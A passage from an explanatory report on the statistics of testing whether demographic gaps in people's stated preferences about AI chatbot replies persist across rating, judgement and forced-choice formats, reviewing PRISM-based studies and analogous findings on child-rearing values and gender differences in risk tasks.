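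*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known study in which researchers gave people oxytocin, a hormone, before they played a game that depended on trusting another player. Oxytocin significantly affected how much money people transferred in this game (p = 0.04, one-tailed), but not in a similar game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

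Chen and colleagues tested whether people who say an attribute matters to them also reward it more in their scores. When they measured each attribute by a single text feature, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety, the association was 0.00 (p = 0.99). When they used a weighted combination of features, it was 0.33 (p = 0.01). Only the second association was significant, but the difference between the two was not (p = 0.06, or 0.13 after correction for several comparisons), so they did not claim that the combination worked better. A measure built from other participants' judgements of each model did give a significantly higher association than the single features, by 0.85 (corrected p = 0.002).

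Two significant gaps can also differ significantly from each other. If the gap is 0.5 in one format and 0.2 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.1, both gaps are significant and so is the difference between them. Testing each gap separately is enough only when the gaps are significant in opposite directions, because then the difference between them is always significant too.

### Showing that a gap vanished

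Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal. Almost all of them relied on a non-significant result, which may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter.

The researcher sets *equivalence bounds*, such as −0.1 and +0.1, and tests whether the gap is above the lower bound and below the upper one. If both tests are significant at 5%, she can treat the gap as absent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

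Lakens describes a study in which people who had seen organic food judged others more harshly. A replication with 184 people found a difference of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The 90% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25, which is inside the replicators' bounds of ±0.384, so they could reject an effect larger than 0.384 in either direction.

The conclusion depends on the bounds, which can be hard to justify. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used ±0.10 standard deviations because earlier research offered no better basis. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect researchers have the resources to detect if they have no theoretical or practical reason for particular bounds. With 100 people per group, that is about ±0.41. Bounds that wide would be useless here, because researchers could conclude that a gap of 0.2 was absent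 in choices even though it was just as large in stated ratings.

A better approach is to set the bounds relative to the original gap. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026), which concerns clinical trials, suggests judging a change relative to the overall effect, because a change of 0.5 is small beside an effect of 5 and large beside one of 0.2. If the gap in stated ratings is 0.2, the researcher might say that it has vanished only if she can rule out a remaining gap half that size in either direction, which gives bounds of ±0.1.

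She can then classify the result as follows, provided the gap in stated ratings was itself significant:

| Conclusion | Gap in choices | Change from stated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Significant, same direction | 90% interval within the bounds |
| Shrinks | Significant, same direction | Significant |
| Vanishes | 90% interval within the bounds | Significant |
| Reverses | Significant, opposite direction | Significant |

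Other results usually leave the question open. In a very large study, though, a gap can be statistically significant and still lie within the bounds. The researcher should then report that the gap exists but is too small to matter.

Claiming that a gap *persists* also requires an equivalence test, this time on the change in the gap between formats. A non-significant interaction isn't enough. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials are rarely large enough to detect interactions, so non-significant results can give a false sense of consistency.

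### How many people this takes

*Power* is the chance that a study detects a gap of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the standardised gap. For a gap of 0.2, this gives 393.

A change of 0.2 in the gap is harder to detect than a gap of 0.2 because the errors of both gaps add up. If different people answer in each format, the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and the study needs about 785 people in each of four cells (women who rate, men who rate, women who choose and men who choose). The total is 3,140 people, four times as many as for the gap itself. If the gap only halves, from 0.2 to 0.1, the total quadruples again, to more than 12,500.

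When the same people answer in both formats, the researcher subtracts each person's stated score from their choice score, then compares the average result for women with the average for men. The subtraction removes anything that affects both of a person's scores equally. If r is the correlation between the two scores within each group, the researcher needs about 785 × (1 − r) people per group.

| What the study must detect | Design | People per group and format | Total people |
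|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 0.2 | One format | 393 | 786 |
| A gap smaller by 0.2 | Different people in each format | 785 | 3,140 |
| A gap smaller by 0.2 | Same people, r = 0 | 785 | 1,570 |
| A gap smaller by 0.2 | Same people, r = 0.3 | 550 | 1,100 |
| A gap smaller by 0.2 | Same people, r = 0.6 | 314 | 628 |

Asking the same people in both formats halves the number of participants needed, even when the correlation between their answers is zero, because each person provides data for both formats. A positive correlation reduces the number further, but the saving may be small in this field, since PRISM's stated ratings correlate only weakly with later feedback. Low reliability also limits the correlation, so with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 it can't exceed 0.49 even if the underlying preferences are identical.

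All these figures are for observed gaps. If both formats have a reliability of 0.5, a true gap of 0.2 appears as 0.14, and every number in the table doubles for a given r.

Equivalence tests need even more people. According to Lakens, if the true gap is zero, a test with bounds of ±0.2 needs 429 people per group, and one with bounds of ±0.1 needs 1,713. With PRISM's 718 women and 757 men, the 90% margin of error is about ±0.09, so an analyst using bounds of ±0.1 could claim that a gap had vanished only if the observed gap was almost exactly zero.

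The precision of a gap estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. PRISM's 122 Black and 969 white participants are only as informative as two groups of 217, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.27 or more. Petrova and colleagues avoided this problem in HUMAINE by setting recruitment targets for 22 demographic groups, including Black and Asian participants in each country. At the £9 an hour they paid, 20 minutes from each of 3,140 people would cost about £9,400 before fees, so studies of this size are feasible.

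It is safer to plan the sample size around the smallest change that would matter than around a gap seen in a small pilot, because small studies can badly misestimate a gap. Brysbaert gives the example of studies that compared the vocabularies of old and young adults. Together, they show that old adults know more words, but studies with about 20 participants found anything from a gap of 1.5 standard deviations in favour of the young to 2.5 in favour of the old.

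### When the groups' answers mean the same thing

To test for measurement invariance (equal intercepts and slopes across groups in the equation for stated ratings), researchers need several questions about each attribute. PRISM has only one item on safety, so researchers can't test invariance for safety from its stated ratings. A new study could include several, such as whether an AI should warn people about risks, refuse to help with violence, or send people with worrying symptoms to a doctor.

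The researcher then fits a model in which one underlying preference accounts for the answers to all these items. She begins with few restrictions and adds more, checking each time whether the model fits much worse.

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What the researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the attribute | No quantities yet |
| Metric | Also the slopes | Relationships with other variables |
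| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average preferences, and so the group gap |
| Strict | Also the amount of error in each item | Also the spread of the raw scores |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that with metric invariance, a one-unit increase in the underlying preference means the same in every group. A researcher could then test whether a stronger concern for safety predicts safer choices equally well among women and men, but she couldn't say which group cares more about safety, because the intercepts might differ.

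What counts as "much worse" is partly a judgement. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows the comparative fit index, which is close to 1 for a good model, to fall by up to 0.010 at each step, and applies similar limits to two other measures. It also notes that researchers disagree about the best measures and limits. With many groups, at least one intercept nearly always differs slightly, so some analysts accept approximate equality. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* does this for a depression questionnaire, with groups defined by combinations of demographic characteristics.

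Invariance tests can miss a group's general tendency to agree when giving stated ratings, because they detect items that behave differently from the rest. If one group agrees more readily with every item by the same amount, the test can pass, and the extra agreement counts as a stronger preference. Including items that contradict the rest, such as "an AI can leave out safety warnings", would help to reveal this tendency.

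The researcher needs scalar invariance across groups in every format that uses a rating scale. If it holds for performance judgements but fails for stated ratings, the gap may change between the two formats only because of the scale. In choice data, unequal noise between groups causes the same problem as unequal slopes do in ratings.

### Many attributes, groups and formats

Comparing two formats on seven attributes and four demographic divisions (gender, age, ethnicity and education) means testing 28 interactions. If no gap really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 76%. Three formats make three pairs and 84 tests, of which about four would be significant by chance.

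Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. Chen and colleagues used it when they tested whether people who said helpfulness mattered more to them also gave more weight to a reply's relevance. In their main analysis, correcting for seven attributes raised the p-value from 0.02 to 0.15. When they used absolute importance instead of each person's relative priorities, the corrected p-value was 0.025. Correcting for the number of tests therefore doesn't protect against choosing the measure after seeing the results.

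After correcting for 28 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0018, and keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about twice as many people. A researcher who names one main test in advance, such as comparing women and men on safety, can run it at the ordinary 5% level and treat the other 27 as exploratory.

No correction makes up for a small sample. Brysbaert describes simulations of an experiment with three real effects of medium size and ten people per group. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the runs, but all three were significant in just 4%. Small studies of preference data could likewise each report a change in a different gap.

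### What a pattern suggests

The size of a single change is rarely enough to identify its cause, but the pattern of changes across attributes and formats narrows down the possible causes. Each pattern below has at least two plausible explanations, and the last column gives a check that would help to tell them apart.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One group gives higher stated ratings to every attribute, but the groups choose alike | A habit of agreeing, or stronger feelings that choices can't show | Add items that call a quality unimportant, and pairs in which more of one quality means less of another |
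| A gap in the stated importance of safety disappears in choices | The responses were about equally safe, or safety gave way to usefulness | Have a panel rate the safety and usefulness of each response |
| All gaps shrink by a similar proportion in one format | Unreliable answers, or weaker differences throughout | Ask some questions twice and correct for reliability |
| A gap appears only in performance judgements | The groups judged different responses, or hold different standards | Have everyone judge the same responses |
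| A gap appears in choices but not in stated ratings | Ratings near the top of the scale, or slight leanings that a forced choice exaggerates | Look at how many people gave the maximum, and let a random half call ties |
| The gap reverses | The groups asked for different things, or safer responses were less useful to one of them | Give everyone the same prompts, and compare pairs with and without refusals |
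| The gap changes only in people's first answers | A wish to be consistent hides the effect of format, or chance | Repeat the study with several days between formats |
| The gap is similar in every format after correction for reliability | A real difference in preference, or an unusual sample of one group | Repeat the study with people recruited in another way |

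## What studies of AI feedback find when the format changes

PRISM's participants gave stated ratings, performance judgements and choice reasons on the same seven attributes. Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's judgements and reasons over all conversations, then correlated these averages with each other and with the stated ratings. For most attributes, judgements and reasons correlated strongly. People who judged their preferred replies to be highly factual, for example, also tended to say that factuality had mattered a lot in choosing them. But both judgements and reasons correlated only weakly with the stated ratings, which participants had given before the conversations.

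Safety was an exception, because even judgements and reasons were much less correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that making a model safer may do little to make people choose it.

The strong correlations on the other attributes are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants gave their reasons right after their judgements, about the same reply and in nearly the same words. Averaging over conversations also doesn't remove a participant's habit of giving high numbers. Chen and colleagues removed it by comparing each answer with the participant's own average for that attribute. When someone judged a reply one standard deviation better than usual on an attribute, the matching reason was 0.55 standard deviations higher. In a model with all seven judgements, the association between a reason and its matching judgement was 0.58 for covering several viewpoints but only 0.20 for safety, the lowest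 of the seven. Judgements of the other attributes had little association with the reason (0.00 to 0.07 on average), so a generally good impression can't explain much of the link. Some participants may still have worked out their reasons from the judgements they had just given.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the correlations with stated ratings may be weak for reasons other than participants' wish to please the researcher. Perhaps none of the replies met a participant's standard, or the conversation had nothing to do with the attribute. The study may also have made other things attractive; a person who cares about safety, for example, might still enjoy a few minutes with a provocative model. The order of the survey items is unlikely to be a cause, because Chen and colleagues found that it shifted stated ratings by 1.4 points at most.

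These correlations cover the whole sample, so they don't show what happens to a gap between groups. Suppose women score 0.2 standard deviations higher than men in both of two formats, but within each gender a person's answers in the two formats are unrelated. The gap is the same in both formats, yet the correlation across equal numbers of women and men is only 0.01. A gap can also disappear when the correlation is high, for example if answers correlate at 0.9 within each gender but women give higher ratings than men in only one of the formats.

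### Whether stated priorities predict scores

Choice reasons are self-reports, so Chen and colleagues also examined the scores participants gave to whole replies. They tested whether people who say an attribute matters to them give higher scores to replies that have more of it. They compared only replies that the same person had scored for the same prompt, so generous raters and easy questions could not affect the result.

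The researchers first needed to measure how much of each attribute a reply had. They wrote a simple text measure for each one and fitted a model of this form:

score = conversation effect + (β + γ × priority) × text measure + other effects + error

Here β is the number of points that one more standard deviation of the text measure adds for a person with average priority. Priority is the person's stated rating of the attribute relative to their other ratings, in standard deviations, and γ is the number of points that each unit of priority adds to β. If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive. The full model included all seven attributes and five other text features, such as length.

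| Attribute | Text measure | β (points) | γ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Phrases such as "be careful" | 0.05 | 0.20 (0.17) |
| Factual | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 | −0.30 (0.28) |
| Helpful | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 | 0.69 (0.30) |
| Well written | Few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented lines of dialogue | 1.58 | 0.13 (0.26) |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | −0.24 (0.17) |
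| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.21) |
| Reflects the user's values | Similarity in meaning to the user's description of themselves | 0.83 | 0.02 (0.19) |

The mean of the seven γ values was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. Even the top of that interval is a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. The means were similar in the American and British samples (0.07 and 0.08), though with standard errors of about 0.2.

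This could mean that people don't reward what they say they value, or that the text measures were poor, and there is good evidence that most of them were. Replies with more cautious phrases did not seem safer to participants (a standardised association of −0.01), and replies with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual (0.01). Longer replies did seem more factual (0.09), but length was not one of the seven measures.

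Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on people's perceptions. They split the participants randomly into two halves and averaged the first half's judgements of each language model's performance, after removing the part that the judges' own stated priorities could predict. They then tested whether participants in the second half gave higher scores to models that the first half considered strong on the attributes those participants prioritised, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. The mean γ was now 0.93 (standard error 0.23), so people who said they prioritised safety tended to favour the models that others found safe.

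However, participants who liked a model tended to judge it good at everything. Across the 21 models, the average correlation between two attributes was 0.92. The association could therefore have come from overall quality, so the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as a concern for safety with a model's creativity. The mean γ fell to −0.06. When they removed each model's overall quality from the measure, the correct pairs still gave 0.29 (standard error 0.08). Stated priorities therefore predict something specific about which models people favour.

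The perceptions have a statistical advantage because they are averaged over many judges, which leaves less random error than a single judgement. People also judged only the replies they had scored highest, so a model's average comes from its more successful replies. Chen and colleagues do not claim to have separated these explanations. Their result does show that, for the same people, whether stated preferences match behaviour can depend on how the analyst measures behaviour.

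*LiteraryTaste*, by Chen and colleagues, also found a weak link. Sixty readers stated their reading preferences and each chose between creative texts in 100 pairs, but the stated preferences were of limited use for modelling the choices. The study is closer to a forced-choice test than PRISM is, but 60 people are far too few to compare demographic groups.

### Features that the survey left out

Length had the largest effect on scores of any feature, although none of the sliders covered it. An extra standard deviation of length added 5.6 points to a reply's score, and lists or headings added 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.1 points. The penalty for refusals may have been 0.4 points smaller among people who gave safety a high priority, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06, or 0.56 after correction for multiple tests).

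People also differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length in the researchers' model was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven gives lower scores to longer replies, other things being equal. Two demographic groups could differ in this preference without the difference appearing in PRISM's stated ratings, because the survey had no item on length.

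Chen and colleagues searched the comments participants wrote after each conversation for requests about length, such as "too long" or "more detail". They found at least one request for shorter replies from 7% of participants and for longer replies from 24%. The search missed about four in five requests, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged weren't requests. Even so, participants who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in their balance of requests for shorter and longer replies. The association remained (0.68 points) when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not help predict the weight they gave length.

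A concrete request predicted behaviour where abstract priorities did not. But the timing also differed, since participants set the sliders before seeing any replies and wrote their comments afterwards. A fairer test would ask people before any conversation whether they like short replies. If concreteness explains the result, group differences in those answers should carry over into choices more than group differences in how important people rate "helpfulness".

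The subject of the conversation also affected the weights. In conversations about controversial subjects, length added 1.7 points more than in free ones, similarity to the prompt added 1.4 fewer, and the penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.2 points smaller. This is a problem for comparisons between groups, because the groups in PRISM talked about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether demographic characteristics predicted the topic, controlling for conversation type. They found that 11% of the associations were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

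Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately for different groups, using choices derived from scores. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. The smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The researchers found that samples of 100 people give very noisy rankings, and some regional groups were smaller than that. Choices do differ between groups in PRISM, but part of each difference comes from the topics discussed and from chance.

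Some differences between people remain when the topic is the same. Kirk and colleagues found sets of nearly identical opening messages from different participants, who still disagreed about the replies. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked "Does God exist?" Sets like this are too small to estimate a gap between believers and non-believers, but a new study could give the same question to several hundred of each.

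### From individual priorities to a gap between groups

Chen and colleagues tested individuals' priorities rather than gaps between demographic groups, but their estimates can give an idea of how large a gap in scores priorities alone could produce. In the statistical model that included all their measures, γ for safety was 0.88 using other people's perceptions. Suppose women place safety 0.2 standard deviations higher among their priorities than men do, and the two groups differ in nothing else. Women would then score an AI model that is one standard deviation safer about 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18 points higher than men would.

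That is tiny on a 100-point scale. Random error in the stated ratings and in the perceptions makes the estimate too low, but even if correcting for it multiplied the figure by five, the gap would be less than a point. A much larger difference between women's and men's scores would probably come from something else, such as their topics, what they perceive as safe, or a preference the survey didn't ask about.

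Chen and colleagues came closest to comparing groups when they tested whether priorities and scores matched better among people who knew language models well. The mean γ for the text measures was 0.26 lower among very familiar participants than among unfamiliar ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.26). The difference was also nearly three times the overall mean γ, so the data were too imprecise to show that the groups were alike.

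The researchers also tested whether demographic information helps predict which of two replies a person will score higher. A model that used no information about the person got 65.8% of pairs right. They then let the weight on each feature vary with people's demographics and experience with AI, and tested the predictions on participants who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85). In an earlier version of the test, planned in advance, they added only demographics, and accuracy fell by 0.32 points, with an interval that just included zero. Extra information can make predictions worse because a model also fits chance patterns in its training data.

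This result is a good reason not to guess an individual's preferences from their demographics, but it doesn't show that different groups choose replies at the same rates. If 60% of women and 55% of men prefer the safer of two replies, the best prediction for everyone is the safer one, so knowing someone's gender doesn't improve the prediction despite the 5-point gap. Demographics can make these predictions more accurate only where the majorities of two groups prefer different replies. A developer who wants to know what percentage of each group a decision would disappoint should estimate those percentages directly.

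### Gender, education and region in free-text wishes

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* compares groups using the free-text answers that PRISM's participants wrote before their conversations. A researcher read all 1,500 answers and noted which of about 50 values each participant asked for, rejected or mentioned with mixed feelings. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Friendliness and care came next at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each. Protection from danger, the category closest to safety, was at 21%.

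The study then used regressions to estimate how requests varied with people's characteristics. The table gives the differences the study highlights, in percentage points, with other characteristics held constant.

| Group | More likely to request | Less likely to request |
|---|---|---|
| Men | – | Friendliness and care (12.5), politeness (5.6), creativity (4.1) |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Critical thinking and admitting uncertainty (11.9), truthfulness (10.7), several viewpoints (6.8) | Politeness (11.2), friendliness and care (8.8) |
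| People from Germanic Europe | Critical thinking and admitting uncertainty (21.4) | – |
| People from the Nordic countries | Adaptation to the user or situation (19.2) | – |
| People from Central and Eastern Europe | Adaptation to the user or situation (8.7) | – |
| People from Latin America | – | Truthfulness (13.3) |
| People from sub-Saharan Africa | – | Several viewpoints (8.0) |

The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested at least 13 values, and they used the same data to decide which demographic categories to keep, which makes the p-values too small. A Bonferroni correction for testing gender on 13 values would require a p-value below 0.004. Of the three gender gaps in the table, only the one in friendliness meets that threshold. The regional gaps are based on few people; for instance, Kirk and colleagues recruited only 37 participants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland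 combined.

Answer length could also produce false gaps, because someone who writes more has more chances to mention any value. In all three gender gaps, men mentioned the value less often, which could happen if they wrote less. Length can't explain the education pattern as easily, since people with higher degrees mentioned some values more often and others less often. The regressions did not control for answer length, although an analyst could easily add it.

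The gaps also depend on how a reader interprets the answers. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and agreement with the first coder was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two disagreed most consistently about a few categories, including friendliness and care, where the gender gap was largest, and adaptation, where the Nordic countries stood out. Both gaps might have been different if the second person had coded all the answers.

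Whether men and women differed significantly in their support for AI guardrails, meaning limits on what a system will say or do, depended on how the researchers coded mixed feelings. Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 106 wanted them, 38 objected and 18 had mixed feelings. When the researchers counted mixed feelings as opposition, men were 26 percentage points less likely than women to be in favour (p = 0.013). When they used a stricter rule and left those 18 people out, the effect of gender was no longer significant. The stricter rule also leaves fewer answers to analyse, so this doesn't prove that the gap itself changed. But a finding that depends on how to count 18 people is a weak basis for giving women and men different guardrails. It also concerns only the 11% of participants who raised the subject without being asked.

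According to the paper, the demographic differences it found may arise because people answered spontaneously, and might not recur if researchers asked them directly. For example, if women and men both want a polite AI but more women have recently had a rude reply, women would mention politeness more often. Both groups might still rate it as equally important.

PRISM's survey had a slider for creativity, so an analyst could compare the gender gap on creativity in the free-text answers with the gap in the same people's stated ratings. The clearest gender gap in the free-text answers was on friendliness and politeness, but the survey had no slider for either, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

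Even people who make the same request can mean different things by it. Some people who wanted truthfulness asked for sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and others wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". Two groups could therefore request truthfulness equally often but choose different replies about vaccines. One participant in PRISM dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

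People may also fail to recognise the quality they asked for. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a group that cares more about truthfulness may not choose more accurate replies than another group if neither can spot the errors.

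### The same replies read and heard

People's judgments of a reply can depend on how they receive it, as well as on what they are asked about it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies, and recruited 106 people in the United States to judge the replies. They randomly assigned half the people to read the replies and half to hear them in a synthetic voice. For each prompt, participants scored both replies on a slider like PRISM's, then said which was better or called a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine read each reply and about nine heard it.

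The researchers averaged the scores and noted which reply scored higher. Readers and listeners preferred the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Random error would cause some disagreement even if speech made no difference. The averages had reliabilities of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. If the differences between replies were equally reliable, readers and listeners with identical preferences should agree on about 78% of prompts. The differences are probably less reliable than that, so 53% may exaggerate the effect of speech. In a separate model that allowed for random error, the effect of speech still varied significantly from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

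On average, however, speech did not favour either reply. An analyst who looked only at the average would have missed that the change in format changed the winner on many prompts. Similarly, a gap between women and men might have the same average size in two formats but come from different prompts in each. A reward model trained on one format would then serve them badly in the other.

Listeners also scored replies about 7 points higher than the original PRISM participants had, while readers scored them only 0.4 points higher. Seven points is more than twice the gender gap that Saakyan and colleagues estimated in PRISM's safety judgements. If older people more often listened to a chatbot and younger people more often read its replies, ratings from everyday use could show an age gap caused only by the voice.

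The study also provides some evidence on how to turn scores into choices. When people called a tie, their two scores differed by 3 to 4 points on average, which supports the five-point threshold that Kirk and colleagues used. When people named a winner, the average difference was 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners, so listeners seem to choose a winner when the scores differ less. An analyst who set a high threshold, such as 30 points, would count many of the listeners' real preferences as ties.

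Broukhim and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, ethnicity and education, but their main results compare text with audio, not demographic groups. Their sample of 94 was also too small to reveal much about group differences. If women and men were equally represented, each condition would have about 23 of each, and the study could reliably detect a change in the gender gap between text and audio only if it were about 1.2 standard deviations or larger.

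### The comparison that is still missing

To test directly whether a gap between demographic groups persists, researchers would collect stated ratings, performance judgements and forced choices about the same attributes from one sample with known demographics, then compare the gap across the three formats. Each study described here includes only part of this design, and there may be no published study that includes all of it.

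| Study | Formats | Same people in each format | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Stated ratings, performance judgements, choice reasons | Yes | None in the comparison of formats |
| Chen and colleagues | Stated ratings, scores for replies | Yes | By familiarity with AI |
| *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* | Free text | One format only | Gender, education, region and others |
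| Broukhim and colleagues | Scores and choices, in text or audio | Scores and choices yes, text and audio no | None in the main results |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Choices and ratings of proposals for regulating AI | Yes | Countries |

The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg comes closest to testing whether demographic differences survive a change in format, because it compared countries using both choices and ratings. The order of the countries was similar in each. But the survey measured support for regulation, which may behave differently from preferences about a chatbot's replies. Differences between countries may also persist where differences between women and men would not.

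PRISM's public data would allow a partial test without new participants. An analyst could calculate the gap between women and men in stated ratings, performance judgements and choice reasons, and test whether it changes between these formats. Given PRISM's sample size and the weak correlation between answers in different formats, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The analyst would also have to account for differences in what women and men talked about.

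The scores for whole replies would be harder to use. An analyst could replace stated priority with gender in the model that Chen and colleagues fitted, to test whether women give more weight than men to a model's perceived safety. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, based on a rough calculation from their standard errors. Stated priorities alone might produce a gap of 0.18 points between women and men, so a result near zero would not show whether that gap had persisted.

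PRISM would still lack forced choices. Researchers could add them by asking new participants to rate how important each of the seven attributes is and then choose between the same pairs of replies from PRISM, without the option of a tie.

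## Group gaps that changed with the question in other fields

Researchers in other fields have found gaps between groups that changed when people rated qualities instead of ranking them, took one kind of gamble instead of another, or met possible partners instead of describing an ideal one. A changed gap can mean that the groups use a rating scale differently, that the formats measure different things, or that the options were too similar for a preference to affect the outcome.

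### Ranking and rating the qualities of a child

In the late 1950s, the sociologist Melvin Kohn began to study which qualities parents want in their children. He found that working-class parents emphasised conformity, such as obedience and good manners, while middle-class parents were more likely to value self-direction, such as responsibility and an interest in how things happen. These findings came from rankings, and in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), Alwin and Krosnick used the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults to examine whether ratings would give the same results. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which appears to be an earlier version of their article, describes the experiment in detail.

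The survey assigned each respondent to one format at random. In the ranking format, people saw 13 qualities and picked the three most desirable, then the most desirable of those three. They also picked the three least important, then the least important of those. In the rating format, people rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The analysis covers 655 parents who ranked and 318 who rated.

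The qualities came out in nearly the same order in both formats (a rank correlation of 0.97), with honesty at the top and acting as a child should at the bottom. But parents who rated the qualities didn't have to choose among them, and on average they called 4.4 of the 13 extremely important.

| Quality | Ranked among the three most desirable | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
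| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Has self-control | 14% | 36% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |

Switching between ratings and rankings changed the relationships between the qualities much more than their order. In the ratings, all 13 qualities correlated positively, so parents who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too. The qualities formed two clusters, self-direction and conformity, which had a correlation of 0.68. In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single dimension. Whether parents who value independence appear to value obedience more or less than other parents therefore depends on which format is used.

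The paper attributes the positive correlations to some parents rating every quality highly. But ranking biases correlations in the negative direction, because every parent's ranks add up to the same total and one quality can rise only if another falls. If the ranks of all 13 qualities vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/12, or about −0.08, even if parents' opinions of the qualities are unrelated. The opposition between self-direction and conformity is therefore partly a product of the ranking format.

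To compare the formats fairly, the researchers used the difference between self-direction and conformity ratings, which removes the effect of a general habit of rating everything highly. They then estimated how this difference and the corresponding dimension in the rankings varied with parents' backgrounds. In the table, positive numbers mean a stronger preference for self-direction, and asterisks mark estimates more than twice their standard error.

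| Characteristic | Rankings | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.50* | 0.37* |
| Occupational prestige | 0.13* | 0.10 |
| Family income | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| White | 0.13* | 0.08 |
| Protestant | −0.16* | 0.13 |
| Catholic | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Variation explained by all six | 44% | 27% |

The education gap was significant and in the same direction in both the rankings and the ratings. The estimated religious gaps changed sign, and the researchers could not explain why. In the rankings, Protestants valued self-direction less than parents who were neither Protestant nor Catholic, but in the ratings they valued it more. However, neither religious estimate in the ratings is distinguishable from zero, and the paper does not test whether any of the estimates differ significantly between formats. The results therefore do not establish that the religious gaps reversed or that the education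 gap shrank.

The form-resistant correlation hypothesis is the expectation that such relationships stay the same in every format. Krosnick and Alwin returned to it in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988) because the research on parents seemed to contradict it.

How parents use the rating scale best explains the positive correlations in the ratings, and it could also explain the weaker link with education. Parents who call everything extremely important reveal nothing about their priorities, so including them weakens any relationship between priorities and background. Too little variation in the options can't be the cause, because both groups of parents considered the same 13 qualities.

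The ranking is not necessarily the truer measure, because some parents may really want a child who is both obedient and curious, and a ranking makes them put one above the other. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) claimed evidence for "the superior validity of ratings" in the subtitle of *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites a 1980 study in which ratings had slightly higher predictive validity, although the paper's own results favoured rankings. People's answers were slightly more consistent over time when they ranked, but ranking took about three times as long.

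The two formats therefore measure partly different things. A ranking, like centred ratings, shows only relative priorities, so a group that ranks a quality low may still want it.

### Women, men and three kinds of gamble

Many economists regard it as established that women avoid risk more than men do. In *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) examined whether this difference depends on the task used to measure it. None of the three main tasks has a rating scale, so a habit of agreeing or of marking the ends of a scale cannot explain any difference in results between tasks.

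In the *Investment Game*, people receive some money, decide how much of it to invest, and keep the rest. The invested part has a 50% chance of paying back two and a half times as much, and otherwise it is lost.

In the Eckel and Grossman task, people pick one of five gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first pays $16 either way. The other four pay $24 or $12, $32 or $8, $40 or $4, and $48 or nothing. The average payment rises from $16 for the first gamble to $24 for the last, but the risk rises too.

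The *Holt and Laury task* consists of ten choices between two gambles. Option A always pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B either $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, each option has a 10% chance of paying its higher amount, and this chance rises by ten points with each choice until it reaches 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payment picks A four times and then switches to B. The longer people stay with A, the more they avoid risk.

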